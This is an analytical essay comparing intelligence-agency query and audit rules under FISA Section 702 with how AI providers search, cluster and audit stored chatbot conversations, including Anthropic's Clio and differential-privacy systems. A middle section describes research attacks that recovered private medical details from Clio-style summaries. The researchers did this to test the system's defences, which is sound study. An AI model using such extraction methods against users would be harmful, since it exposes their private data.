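The problem came up again in the court's ruling of 17 March 2026, which objected to filter tools at several agencies. The opinion is still secret, so most details come from leaks. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agencies must rebuild the tools. According to that report, the court held that narrowing the results to an American's messages turns a search for a foreigner into a search for the American. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) adds that the FBI had been using a second tool much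 like the first, apparently with the Justice Department's approval.

The agencies can argue that a filter only saves time, because an agent who has properly retrieved all the broker's messages may already read every one of them, including the engineer's. But without a filter, an agent with thousands of messages to read will probably never notice the engineer, and a filter makes it easy to study one American after another. If the court's reported reasoning is right, the safeguards should depend on whose messages the agent is trying to read, not on which tool the agent uses to find them.

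The missing searches also affect the statistics. The Brennan Center argues that the true number of US-person queries in 2024 is probably unknowable, and that the reported improvement in compliance is unreliable because nobody audited the filter searches. The first criticism seems right. As for the second, the error rates are still some evidence about compliance in ordinary queries, but agents may have used the filters for the searches that were hardest to justify.

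Goitein wants Congress to redefine a query as any search meant to find or open an American's information, whatever method the agency uses. The government has kept the ruling secret past the 180-day legal deadline for releasing significant opinions. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for the opinion.

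### Searching by meaning

Language models could make this loophole much wider. An ordinary search looks for words or identifiers that someone types. A model can convert a question and each stored message into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, then retrieve the messages closest to the question. Just Security gives the example of asking who is organizing a protest. The model could find a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though nobody had entered that person's name.

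An FBI agent could likewise ask which suppliers had turned the broker down and get the engineer's email about the valve. This would still count as a query under the FBI's rules, so the agent would need a foreign intelligence purpose. But the extra protections depend on whether the search terms are likely to identify an American. Lawyers could argue about whether this question qualifies, and software that looks for names and email addresses would probably miss it. A model can also write and refine its own searches, and it may then be hard to tell from the human's original question what the model looked up.

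One possible fix is to apply the rule to results as well as search terms. The FBI's 2019 system hid results until the agent gave a reason, and an agency could do the same whenever a model returned an American's messages. But almost any search about a foreigner may turn up some Americans, so agents would have to give reasons constantly and would soon write them without thinking. It would be more practical to require a reason only when the agent opens several messages from the same American or asks the model a follow-up question about that person.

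### Whether a search should need a warrant

The FBI would generally need a warrant to read the engineer's email in an ordinary investigation. Civil liberties groups call the searches "backdoor" searches because the government collects the email without a warrant, on the grounds that its target is a foreigner, and then searches it for the American's messages. They also argue that internal rules have been tried for a long time. The Brennan Center wants agents to get a criminal warrant or an individual FISA order before they open an American's messages. *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* (Cameron, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill to require warrants for the FBI's searches, which was pending in Congress before Section 702 lapsed in June.

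The government's main objection to requiring warrants is speed. As Nextgov/FCW summarizes it, the agencies argue that warrants would slow urgent investigations and keep analysts from acting on hunches. But the existing standard already requires specific facts, so analysts aren't supposed to act on hunches alone. Speed is a better argument. Early in an investigation, an agent may have good reason to look someone up but nothing close to probable cause, and the search may show that the person is harmless.

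The objection about victims is probably the strongest. If foreign hackers are attacking a power company, the FBI may search for the company's name to find out what the hackers have taken. The company has done nothing wrong, so the FBI may have no probable cause to show a judge. The FBI estimated that in 2025 it used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person or company it searched for, and 3,934 for people who were targets or subjects of its investigations. Protective searches are therefore a fairly small part of the total, and Congress could exempt those where the victim agrees or the danger is immediate.

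A warrant rule would also give the judges more work, though they would receive fewer applications than there are queries if agents needed a warrant only to open the results. In one three-month period in 2024, FBI staff opened results from 62 of 348 crime-only searches. If the same share held for all 7,413 terms in 2025, there would be about 1,300 applications a year, almost five times the number of individual orders the FISA court issued that year. This is a very rough estimate, since crime-only searches may not be typical. The old crime-only rule also shows that a court-order requirement does little if the agency decides for itself when the requirement applies and nobody checks.

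The courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. The main case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, who learned only after his conviction on terrorism charges that some of the evidence against him came from Section 702 surveillance. In 2019 a federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to review the searches separately from the collection. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled in December 2024, in a decision made public the next month, that the FBI's searches had violated the Fourth Amendment. She wrote, as quoted in The Blaze, that acquiring someone's messages by chance "does not automatically permit the government to search among" them without a warrant. But she refused to throw out the evidence, so Hasbajrami stayed in prison.

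According to EFF's *Decoding 702*, the ruling means that such searches ordinarily need a warrant. But a single trial judge issued it, and other courts don't have to follow it. In February 2025 and again in March, the FISA court instead asked whether the Section 702 program as a whole is reasonable, counting the query rules among its safeguards. It didn't require each search to qualify for its own exception to the warrant requirement. The dispute is therefore over whether a search is a new event or a later step in a collection that was already lawful. Hall's view that it is a new event fits the facts better, because the agent who looks up the engineer has a new purpose and a new person in mind.

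### Searches of stored chats

AI providers store chats that people wrote to get help with their work or their marriages, so an employee who searches those chats for signs of fraud is using them for a new purpose. Searches need tighter limits than the broad reasons OpenAI gives for letting staff open chats, because a search can reach people whom no classifier has flagged and who never asked the provider for help.

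The FBI's experience suggests different rules for different kinds of search:

| What the employee searches for | Acceptable purpose | Check before the results appear |
|---|---|---|
| One user's account | Following up a flag, a request for help or a legal order | A written reason |
| A named person in other users' chats | Investigating a specific threat to that person | A written reason and a lawyer's approval |
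| A description, such as a type of scam | Finding other users who are running the same scheme | A written reason and a limit on how many chats the employee may open |
| A long list of accounts | Tracing accounts with evidence of a link | A reason for including each account, and a lawyer's approval |

The provider should ban employees from searching for its critics, its competitors or their own acquaintances. It could require a senior lawyer's approval to look up a journalist or a politician. Tools for fixing faults or answering billing questions should exclude chat content unless the employee deliberately includes it, since Justice Department lawyers found that many of the FBI's improper searches were unintentional.

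The written reason should be a sentence or two of facts, such as "this account sent the same fake invoice as three accounts we banned on Tuesday". A drop-down option labeled "safety investigation" would fit nearly any search. An investigator following a fraud ring may run dozens of searches in an afternoon, so to save time, one reason could cover a whole case, as long as the investigator has to add a fact for each new person. Otherwise, a single reason could justify searches about many people, as in the batch job.

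A provider's published count of staff searches would be useful if it included the searches themselves, the different people whose chats came up, and the people whose chats somebody opened. It would have to cover filters, searches by contractors and searches that an AI agent ran on an employee's behalf, and it should separate searches that began with a government request. Counting only the names and accounts that staff looked up would miss searches by content. If an investigator asked a model to find chats that resemble a romance scam, got 40,000 matches and read 200 of them, the provider would report zero searches.

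Providers may also run a new classifier over old chats. This searches the history of every user whose chats it covers, even though nobody has typed a name or a question. Counting the scan as one search would understate its reach, but counting each account as a search would make all other searches a tiny share of the total. Providers should report these scans separately, with the number of accounts scanned and the number of people whose chats staff then read.

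## Studying AI use in aggregate

A provider can learn a good deal about misuse without anyone reading individual chats. Software can sort a million conversations by subject and show staff only the subjects and how common each is. Anthropic built the best-documented system of this kind, which it introduced in 2024 as Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

Suppose the owner of a bakery in Dayton asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write forty five-star reviews of the bakery under invented names. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe what happens to such a chat:

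1. A small language model reads the chat and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so the answer might be "write fake positive reviews for a food business".
2. Software groups the answers that are close in meaning, using the same technique as a search by meaning. One run can produce thousands of groups.
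3. The system drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts. If nobody else had asked for fake reviews, the bakery's group would disappear here.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
5. Another model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. To pass, a summary must leave at least a few thousand people it could be about.

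Staff then see the size of a group with a name such as "Write fake customer reviews", but not the bakery's chat. In 2024, processing 100,000 chats this way cost about $49, much less than paying people to read them.

In the original tests, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages with a known mix of topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. To test privacy, Anthropic ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and used a model to check for identifying information at each stage. The model found some in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the short answers, and none of the final summaries.

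These results come from 2024 models, and a model graded privacy, though it had scored 98% on a separate test. The larger limitation is that the privacy evaluation measured how often private details were revealed by accident, not what would happen if someone tried to extract them.

### When Anthropic links groups to accounts

Clio's main advantage for safety work is that it can reveal misuse that no single chat would show. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Clio also found a network of automated accounts using one elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play, and some accounts reselling access to Claude.

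But to act on a group description, staff have to find out which accounts are in the group, and the research version of Clio is designed to prevent that. Anthropic therefore uses a different version for enforcement, which skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check and produces results that can be linked to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a small number of authorized staff can view the linked results.

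Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic did such runs after it released a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US elections. It also ran Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations, but excluded trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. When a group of chats looked suspicious, designated staff could read the flagged chats. Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on a group alone.

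Aggregate analysis can therefore reveal a pattern of misuse, but it can't identify an offender unless someone removes the privacy protection. Clio then becomes a powerful way to search stored chats, and it needs the same kind of limits as other searches. The published safeguards mostly cover who may see the linked results, not what grounds they need to see them.

A masking rule like the one suggested earlier for flagged chats would help. Investigators would see only a group's description until they had written down why it suggested misuse. Staff already worked in roughly this order in the election runs, reviewing the groups and then examining only some of them more closely. However, a minimum group size would hide small conspiracies, so a provider would need an exception for those.

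Clio can also help find the classifiers' mistakes, which can't be done from flags alone. Anthropic had a model score a random sample of chats for signs of harm, then compared the scores with its classifiers' flags for each group of chats. The classifiers often flagged résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

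This works for common mistakes but not for rare dangers. In the earlier illustrative example, one user in a million was planning serious violence, so a random sample of a million users would include about one such person. Clio would either drop that person's chat or group it with many harmless ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

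### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic mostly used Clio to answer its own questions for the first year or so. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

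The researchers wrote the questions but never saw a chat. Anthropic ran the questions, and its staff checked every group description before handing over the results. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information, and anything that might help people break its rules, but had no other say in them. The Stanford researchers found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

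Some of the groups described prohibited uses of Claude. Anthropic shared most of these with the researchers but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. These omissions affected less than 5% of both the groups and the conversations in each study. When a study finds violations, Anthropic also sends the aggregate results to its enforcement team.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) strongly advises against using these results to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. Clio's instructions favor descriptions that clearly name a harm, and the model tends to find a problem whenever it is prompted for one. Ordinary legal guidance can end up in a group called "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same chats will also produce different groups.

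The privacy protection makes such errors harder to catch, because nobody can read the chats behind a strange result. The researchers tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the question was badly worded.

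Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the user wants fake reviews. That is better, but because of the base-rate problem, a count of very rare misuse could still be almost entirely false positives. The studies are therefore much better evidence of what kinds of misuse exist than of how common they are.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit of the data it was about to publish. It gave specialists at Imperial College London the group descriptions, two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify users, and they couldn't identify any. They linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since the project had many unrelated users, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

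### Medical histories recovered from summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study accepted for the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, reached a less reassuring result. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and fed it public chats mixed with artificial medical ones. They then tried to infer a particular patient's illness from the published summaries, knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

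Using a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the researchers recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats, and they were almost always right when they made a guess. With Claude models, which Clio's instructions were written for, they recovered it from 17%. Success also fell as the collection grew. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, they recovered only 2% of the histories, even though they now knew five symptoms per patient. They also tested the model that checks summaries for private details and found that it missed serious leaks.

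The attack requires an outsider to get their own conversations into the data. When the researchers reported it, Anthropic questioned how feasible that was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to the system. In its appendix, Anthropic argues that such an attack would be far too difficult to be worth the reward. Anthropic publishes a study's dates only after it ends, samples at random from a very large volume of traffic, and has people review the results.

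Annamalai and colleagues don't consider the Imperial audit conclusive, and they would prefer that auditors assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today. Opening the system to more researchers lets more people know about a study in advance, and publishing the summaries gives outsiders a reason to attack the system.

The 2% result and the size of Claude's traffic suggest that the data published in August is probably safe from this attack. But that conclusion depends on a guess about how much effort an attacker would make, and a person with a serious illness may not want to rely on it.

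Simpler safeguards also reduce how much can be published. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted fake email addresses and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial chats, sorted the chats into groups, and had software summarize each group by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 chats per group and blanking out identifiers stopped the leaks, but reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The test was fairly easy to pass, because the software that blanked out identifiers was set up to recognize the kinds of strings that had been planted.

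### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't rely on a model to recognize private details. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. In its simplest form, it compares two collections of chats, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra chat. Let M be the process that turns a collection into a published result, with some randomness in it, and let E be any set of possible results. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E:

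P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 (e^ε) times as likely with the extra chat as without it. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, often around one in a million.

Say that 120 people have asked a chatbot how to fake an invoice, and that the engineer in Ohio may or may not be the 121st. Before publishing the size of the group, the provider adds a random whole number to it, which can be negative. The chance of adding k is proportional to e^(−ε|k|), so small changes are the most likely. At ε = 1 the chances are:

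| Published size | If the true size is 120 | If the true size is 121 |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | 17% | 6% |
| 120 | 46% | 17% |
| 121 | 17% | 46% |
| 122 | 6% | 17% |

Someone who reads "121" can't tell whether the engineer asked. If they had thought the odds were even, they should now put the chance that the engineer asked at no more than 73%. Setting ε to 0.1 would lower that limit to about 52%, but the published size would be off by about ten on average. An error of ten hardly matters for a group of 12,000, but it makes the size of a group of 15 close to meaningless.

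The formula also shows why this kind of analysis can't catch a lone attacker. If an alarm with differential privacy at ε = 1 went off 90% of the time when one particular would-be killer's chat was in the data, it would have to go off at least 33% of the time when that chat was absent. But noise of one or two, or even ten, doesn't hide a network of 500 spam accounts.

### Urania and Calliope

Clio publishes written descriptions as well as counts, and random noise is easy to add to a count but can't be added to text in the same way. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by withholding the chats from the model that writes the descriptions.

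Their system groups the chats with a noisy method, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups that come out too small. For a sample of chats in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the top keywords to a second model, which writes the description. Since the second model works only from protected information, its description can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

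The Google researchers measured how much the privacy protections worsened the results by comparing them with those of a simplified, unprotected version of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the unprotected version found. At the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The noisy grouping method seemed to be the main cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that it leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. That would be a serious problem for a safety team, because safety teams are often looking for unusual conversations.

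The system's useful results came with very weak formal privacy guarantees. Each step adds to the total ε, which is at least 4 even at the strictest setting. An ε of 4 allows a result to be about 55 times as likely with a chat as without it. At the loosest setting the total is at least 16, which raises that ratio to almost nine million (e^16). The formal guarantee is then close to meaningless, though the system may leak much less in practice.

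*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a system that Google researchers published in October, drops the grouping method. A model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each document. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and discards rare keywords, and a model proposes topics from those that remain. It then assigns each summary to a topic and repeats the process within each topic to find narrower ones.

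Under strict privacy, this mostly makes the topics broader, whereas Urania starts to produce poor groups with poor descriptions. Calliope did much better than Urania in a test where a judge had to match a handful of documents to the right description. The two were about even when the judge had to spot a document that didn't belong in its group. Calliope also cost more, at about $175 against $40 for a collection of over a million short requests. The test collections included banking questions and film reviews but no chatbot conversations, so it isn't clear how well the system would work on long, messy chats.

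Calliope can mislead people studying misuse if its privacy setting is so strict that no keywords remain, because the model can still propose sensible-looking topics from its general knowledge. A safety team might then read a plausible list of scams that was not based on what users had done. The noisy topic sizes would give some warning of this, so the team should always read the topics alongside them.

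Both systems, as tested, protect one chat or document at a time. Someone who has discussed the same illness in 50 chats gets a much weaker guarantee, because in the worst case ε grows with the number of chats. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) fixes this by capping each user's total contribution. However, its method measures only concepts on a preset list, so it could track known scams but would miss a new one.

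Differential privacy also protects people only from those who read the published results. The provider still has the original chats, and its authorized staff can open them. Differential privacy is therefore a good choice for public reports and outside research, but it can't replace rules on what the provider does internally.

### The missing estimate of incidental collection

For years, the NSA has resisted a similar request for an aggregate figure. According to The Intercept's *Trump Wants NSA Program Reauthorized* (2017), Senator Ron Wyden first asked in 2011 for an estimate of how many Americans' communications the agency collected under Section 702. In July 2011, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that it was "not reasonably possible" to identify the number of people in the United States whose communications the agency might have reviewed.

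*Ron Wyden's History of Bogus Excuses* (emptywheel, 2017) points out that the NSA was doing a count of this kind at the time. Judge Bates was pressing the agency about upstream collection, and it then reviewed about 50,000 transactions by hand to produce an estimate for that part of the program. The count was narrower than Wyden wanted, but it shows that the agency could produce an estimate from a sample when a court insisted.

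Officials have given three main reasons for refusing:

- **Resources.** Wyden and Senator Mark Udall asked two inspectors general in 2012 whether an estimate was feasible. The reply, which TheBlaze's *Ironic NSA Won't Reveal Number of Americans Spied Upon Citing Privacy Protection* (2012) quotes, was that it was beyond the capacity of the NSA inspector general's office, and that assigning enough people to it would probably get in the way of the agency's mission.
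- **Privacy.** Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators in 2017 that the NSA would have to research people of no intelligence interest to find out whether they were US persons. HuffPost's *Intelligence Officials Can't Say How Many Americans They Spy On* reports that he also thought this would waste analysts' time.
- **Accuracy.** Coats said that even if the agency set those concerns aside, it could not produce an accurate figure.

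Lawmakers and congressional staff told Fortune (2017) that Coats's refusal broke a promise senior officials had made under President Obama. Restore the Fourth wrote to Avril Haines, a later Director of National Intelligence, and to the NSA's director to complain that there was still no public estimate (*The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance*).

The privacy argument has merit, because an email address doesn't reveal its owner's citizenship, and researching the owner to find out is an intrusion. But there are ways to reduce the harm. *Wyden Suggests Ways to Estimate Americans Swept Up Under Foreign Surveillance Program*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes a proposal to count people located in the United States instead of US persons, which might avoid some of that research. Lawfare suggested that the agency could destroy the sampled messages as soon as it had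 reviewed them. It also noted, in partial defense of the agency, that Wyden had described the number he wanted in at least two ways.

The accuracy argument is much weaker. Coats ruled out an "exact, accurate, meaningful, and responsive" method of counting, but members of the House had asked "simply for a rough estimate". If reviewers looked at 10,000 randomly chosen messages and found that 5% involved someone in the United States, the sampling error would be less than half a percentage point either way. Reviewers would misjudge some people's locations, but an estimate off by a factor of two would still give Congress far more information than it has now.

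AI providers could produce a comparable count more easily. They could use a model to check whether each chat in a random sample contains private messages or medical details belonging to someone other than the user, then publish the total with a little noise added. Nobody would have to look up the people whose information appeared, though staff would need to read a few hundred of the chats to estimate how often the model was wrong.

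## Audits, access logs and the reporting of violations

Rules on searching and keeping data do little unless someone can find out when staff break them. Intelligence agencies have several layers of checks to detect violations, but most of these rely on information from the people being checked.

| Layer | What it can find | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Who searched for what, and when | Software that records every way of reaching the data |
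| Agency compliance staff | Missing approvals, typing errors, patterns across offices | A budget, and managers who want to hear bad news |
| Justice Department lawyers | Searches without a good enough reason | The agency's logs and its employees' explanations |
| Inspectors general | Deliberate misuse and failures of management | Documents, witnesses, and a decision to investigate |
| Reports to the FISA court | Violations that may require a judge to change the rules | Someone noticing the violation and describing it correctly |

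The FBI sends the Justice Department's lawyers logs of its Section 702 searches every week. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the lawyers can't log in to the FBI's systems. They read the logs, ask agents about doubtful searches, and visit field offices. Their review of searches for Americans covers only those that agents have labeled as such. Reviewers found 64 searches for Americans with the wrong label, 57 of which also lacked the required approval. One employee had deliberately used the wrong label to read the results without writing a reason.

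A log review also cannot find searches that the system never recorded, such as those made with the FBI's filter tool. The department's lawyers sometimes watch agents use the system during visits, and have occasionally found troublesome functions that way. The FBI switched the filter back on later in 2025, after changing it to record each use.

Reports of violations have changed the FISA court's work. Between 1978 and 2001, the court mostly granted warrants, and it issued more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*). It now also has to deal with the government's errors and misstatements.

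### The phone-records violations of 2009

The main privacy rule of the phone-records program allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers it had specific reasons to connect with a terrorist group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Judge Walton signed that March, describes how the agency had broken this rule every day since the program began in May 2006.

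The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. As new call records arrived each day, software compared them with the list and notified analysts of any match. The agency did not check whether a number met the court's standard until it was about to analyze that number further. On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or about 11%, met the standard.

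The NSA explained that some staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, meaning records already placed in certain databases. Walton found this hard to believe. The NSA decided when to archive records, so on that reading it could have avoided the rule whenever it liked.

The court had required regular reports on the NSA's compliance with the rules, but they were wrong. In the first, in August 2006, the NSA told the court that the alert list had 3,980 numbers and that every foreign one met the standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it, and an NSA witness vouched for it at a hearing. The agency repeated much the same description in every later report, up to December 2008.

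The NSA said its lawyers and operations staff had never fully understood what the other group meant by the terms in the report. It also admitted that no single person fully understood how the system worked technically. Each reviewer could therefore approve the description without knowing whether it matched what the software did.

According to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009), the violation came to light when Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with the NSA at a briefing there on 9 January 2009. Six days later, the department notified the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), which then demanded the name and title of everyone in the executive branch who had known that the list contained unapproved numbers.

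The NSA's director also ordered a review of how the call records moved through all the agency's systems. By 18 February it had found a second automated tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since 2006. This seems to have been the most useful check, because it examined the systems directly instead of relying on people's descriptions of them.

The NSA's earlier fixes had not worked well either. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing they were in that database. The NSA retrained them and changed its search tool so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst did not install the new version, and two others searched for 280 unapproved numbers that winter. Separately, the NSA discovered that a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked since the agency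 activated a collection site about six months earlier.

Walton concluded that the program's privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". He still let the NSA collect the records, because the government insisted that they were vital to national security, but he took away its normal access to them:

- Only certain technical staff could use the data, to maintain it, check compliance, or build and test fixes.
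- For intelligence searches, the NSA had to ask the court's permission case by case.
- If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search first, but it had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.
- After finishing its technical review, the NSA had to report any further violations and show that it had tested its fixes.

The penalty was well designed because it stopped most of the intrusion and gave the NSA a strong reason to repair its systems, without making a judge decide whether to end a counterterrorism program. The court restored normal access in September, but the problems continued. Donohue cites an opinion from that November about search results that the NSA had emailed to 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training.

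The violations went on for more than two and a half years before they were detected, so detection was much weaker than the penalty. *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (Margulies, 2021) proposes giving the court a special master for technology, an expert who would help it understand the agencies' systems. In 2006, such an expert might have asked for a list of every program that read the incoming records, and that list would probably have exposed the problem.

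### The NSA's error count and its staff abuses

After 2009 the NSA appointed a director of compliance and roughly quadrupled its oversight staff. An internal audit from May 2012, which Snowden leaked to The Washington Post, counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules in a year at the agency's headquarters and nearby sites.

That number is hard to interpret. Many of the incidents involved foreign targets whose phones had entered the United States, which the NSA couldn't always detect immediately. But one incident involved 3,032 files that the agency had kept after the FISA court ordered it to destroy them. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how much harm they did. The rate was also rising, which could mean that the NSA was making more mistakes or that its larger compliance staff was finding more of them.

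Most of these errors were unintentional. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, listed 12 substantiated cases of deliberate violations since 2003. Many involved staff spying on partners, former partners or people they had met socially. One woman had looked into a foreign number she found in her husband's phone. Another said she routinely checked the numbers of foreigners she met, to make sure they weren't "shady characters".

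Both women reported themselves. NSA officials told The Wall Street Journal that most such cases were discovered because employees admitted to them, sometimes when they faced a polygraph test to renew a security clearance. Audits caught some people. One military member looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. But another man listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years before one of them became suspicious.

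If most known offenders confessed, others probably kept quiet. The count of twelve is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show that abuse was rare.

Random audits are much better at finding common mistakes than rare abuse. Suppose staff run a million searches, and auditors check 3,000 of them at random. If one search in a thousand breaks the rules, the auditors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only ten of the million searches are about employees' former partners, the chance of finding one is about 3%. Catching those employees requires software that checks every log for warning signs, such as a search for someone who has lived at the employee's address.

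### MI5's data-handling failures

The NSA misunderstood its own system in 2009. At MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, senior staff knew about serious problems for years before they told the outside overseer.

MI5 had stored intercepted and other sensitive data in a computer environment where it could not be sure of controlling copies, limiting access or deleting material on time. It did not report this to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies, until February 2019. By then, judicial commissioners had been approving MI5's warrants under the double lock based on incorrect assurances.

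The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019, and it criticized serious failings at the highest levels of the agency. It also found that the Home Office had enough warning by December 2016 to make further inquiries, and that home secretaries had unlawfully continued to approve warrants without making them.

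The tribunal ruled publicly that MI5 had broken the law, but it refused to cancel the warrants or order the agency to delete the data. Managers might conclude from this that late disclosure carries little risk. A duty to report violations needs a short deadline, and a penalty for missing it that is worse than the embarrassment of reporting.

### The FBI's internal audit office

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing is a useful test of how durable internal oversight is. Attorney General William Barr authorized it in 2020, after the errors in the Carter Page applications and a series of improper Section 702 searches. Its first audit of searches found that 82% of a sample met the standard, and its second, covering a later period, found that 96% did.

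In May 2025, news outlets relayed a New York Times report that FBI Director Kash Patel had closed the bureau's internal office overseeing surveillance compliance. Gizmodo's *FBI Director Kash Patel Abruptly Closes Internal Watchdog Office Overseeing Surveillance Compliance* added that the office's head, Cindy Hall, had left abruptly after federal hiring freezes blocked efforts to expand it.

Describing the office as "closed" appears to be too strong. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that the FBI was moving the office into its Inspection Division and replacing its top post, an assistant director, with a section chief. The move was still awaiting the Justice Department's approval, but an acting section chief was already in charge. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet with figures for 2025, still lists the office as one of two bodies that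 review all the FBI's searches for Americans.

The office survived, but in a weaker position. Its national security unit had three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. The contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026. It had no lawyers of its own. The inspector general found the staff diligent and competent, but couldn't yet tell how the reorganization would affect their work.

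Justice Department lawyers, who don't work for the FBI, provide some backup by reviewing the same searches. But the 2024 law that required them to review every search for an American set that requirement to expire by 20 April 2026. The inspector general urged the department to continue the reviews after that, and the FBI promised to cooperate, but the reviews could be dropped more easily once the law no longer required them.

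The inspector general's own office may shrink too. The Justice Department's budget request for 2027 would give it about $107.5 million, 28% less than in 2026. None of these changes required repealing a surveillance rule, but they can leave an agency much less able to find out who is breaking the rules.

There is a case for cutting some of the checks. The audit office and the department's lawyers were duplicating much of their work, and some FBI employees complained of "audit fatigue". The inspector general agreed that the audit office should concentrate on what the lawyers don't cover. That would be a sensible way to save effort, but it is different from leaving the office short of staff.

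### "Is it allowed?" and "should we?"

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, criticizes this approach as incomplete in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). She argues that the agencies became very good at asking whether the rules allowed an activity but paid much less attention to whether it was worth the intrusion. Once the lawyers had approved an activity, often nobody else had the job of arguing against it.

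The agencies' defenders point to the thousands of errors that the NSA counted and reported. They argue that an agency that wanted to hide abuse would not employ hundreds of people to record its mistakes. They also argue that errors are inevitable in such a large operation, and that 2,776 errors are few relative to everything the NSA does.

This reply is fairly convincing about good faith but less convincing as proof that the system works, because compliance staff can report only the errors they notice, and the reports of 2006 to 2008 were false even though the people who wrote them apparently believed them. It also doesn't answer Schlanger. Even if the NSA had followed every rule of the phone-records program, the program would still have collected nearly everyone's call records and produced little of value.

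Walton did question whether the program was useful in 2009. The government had cited 275 NSA reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that resulted. The opening of preliminary investigations did not impress him, and he ordered the FBI's director to explain the program's value under oath. But he asked only after the compliance failures had destroyed his trust, and he still relied on the government for the answer.

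As the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, Paul Abbate had to approve its searches on politicians and journalists. He told the inspector general that he considered whether each search was necessary. He turned down several that might well have been legal, because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way.

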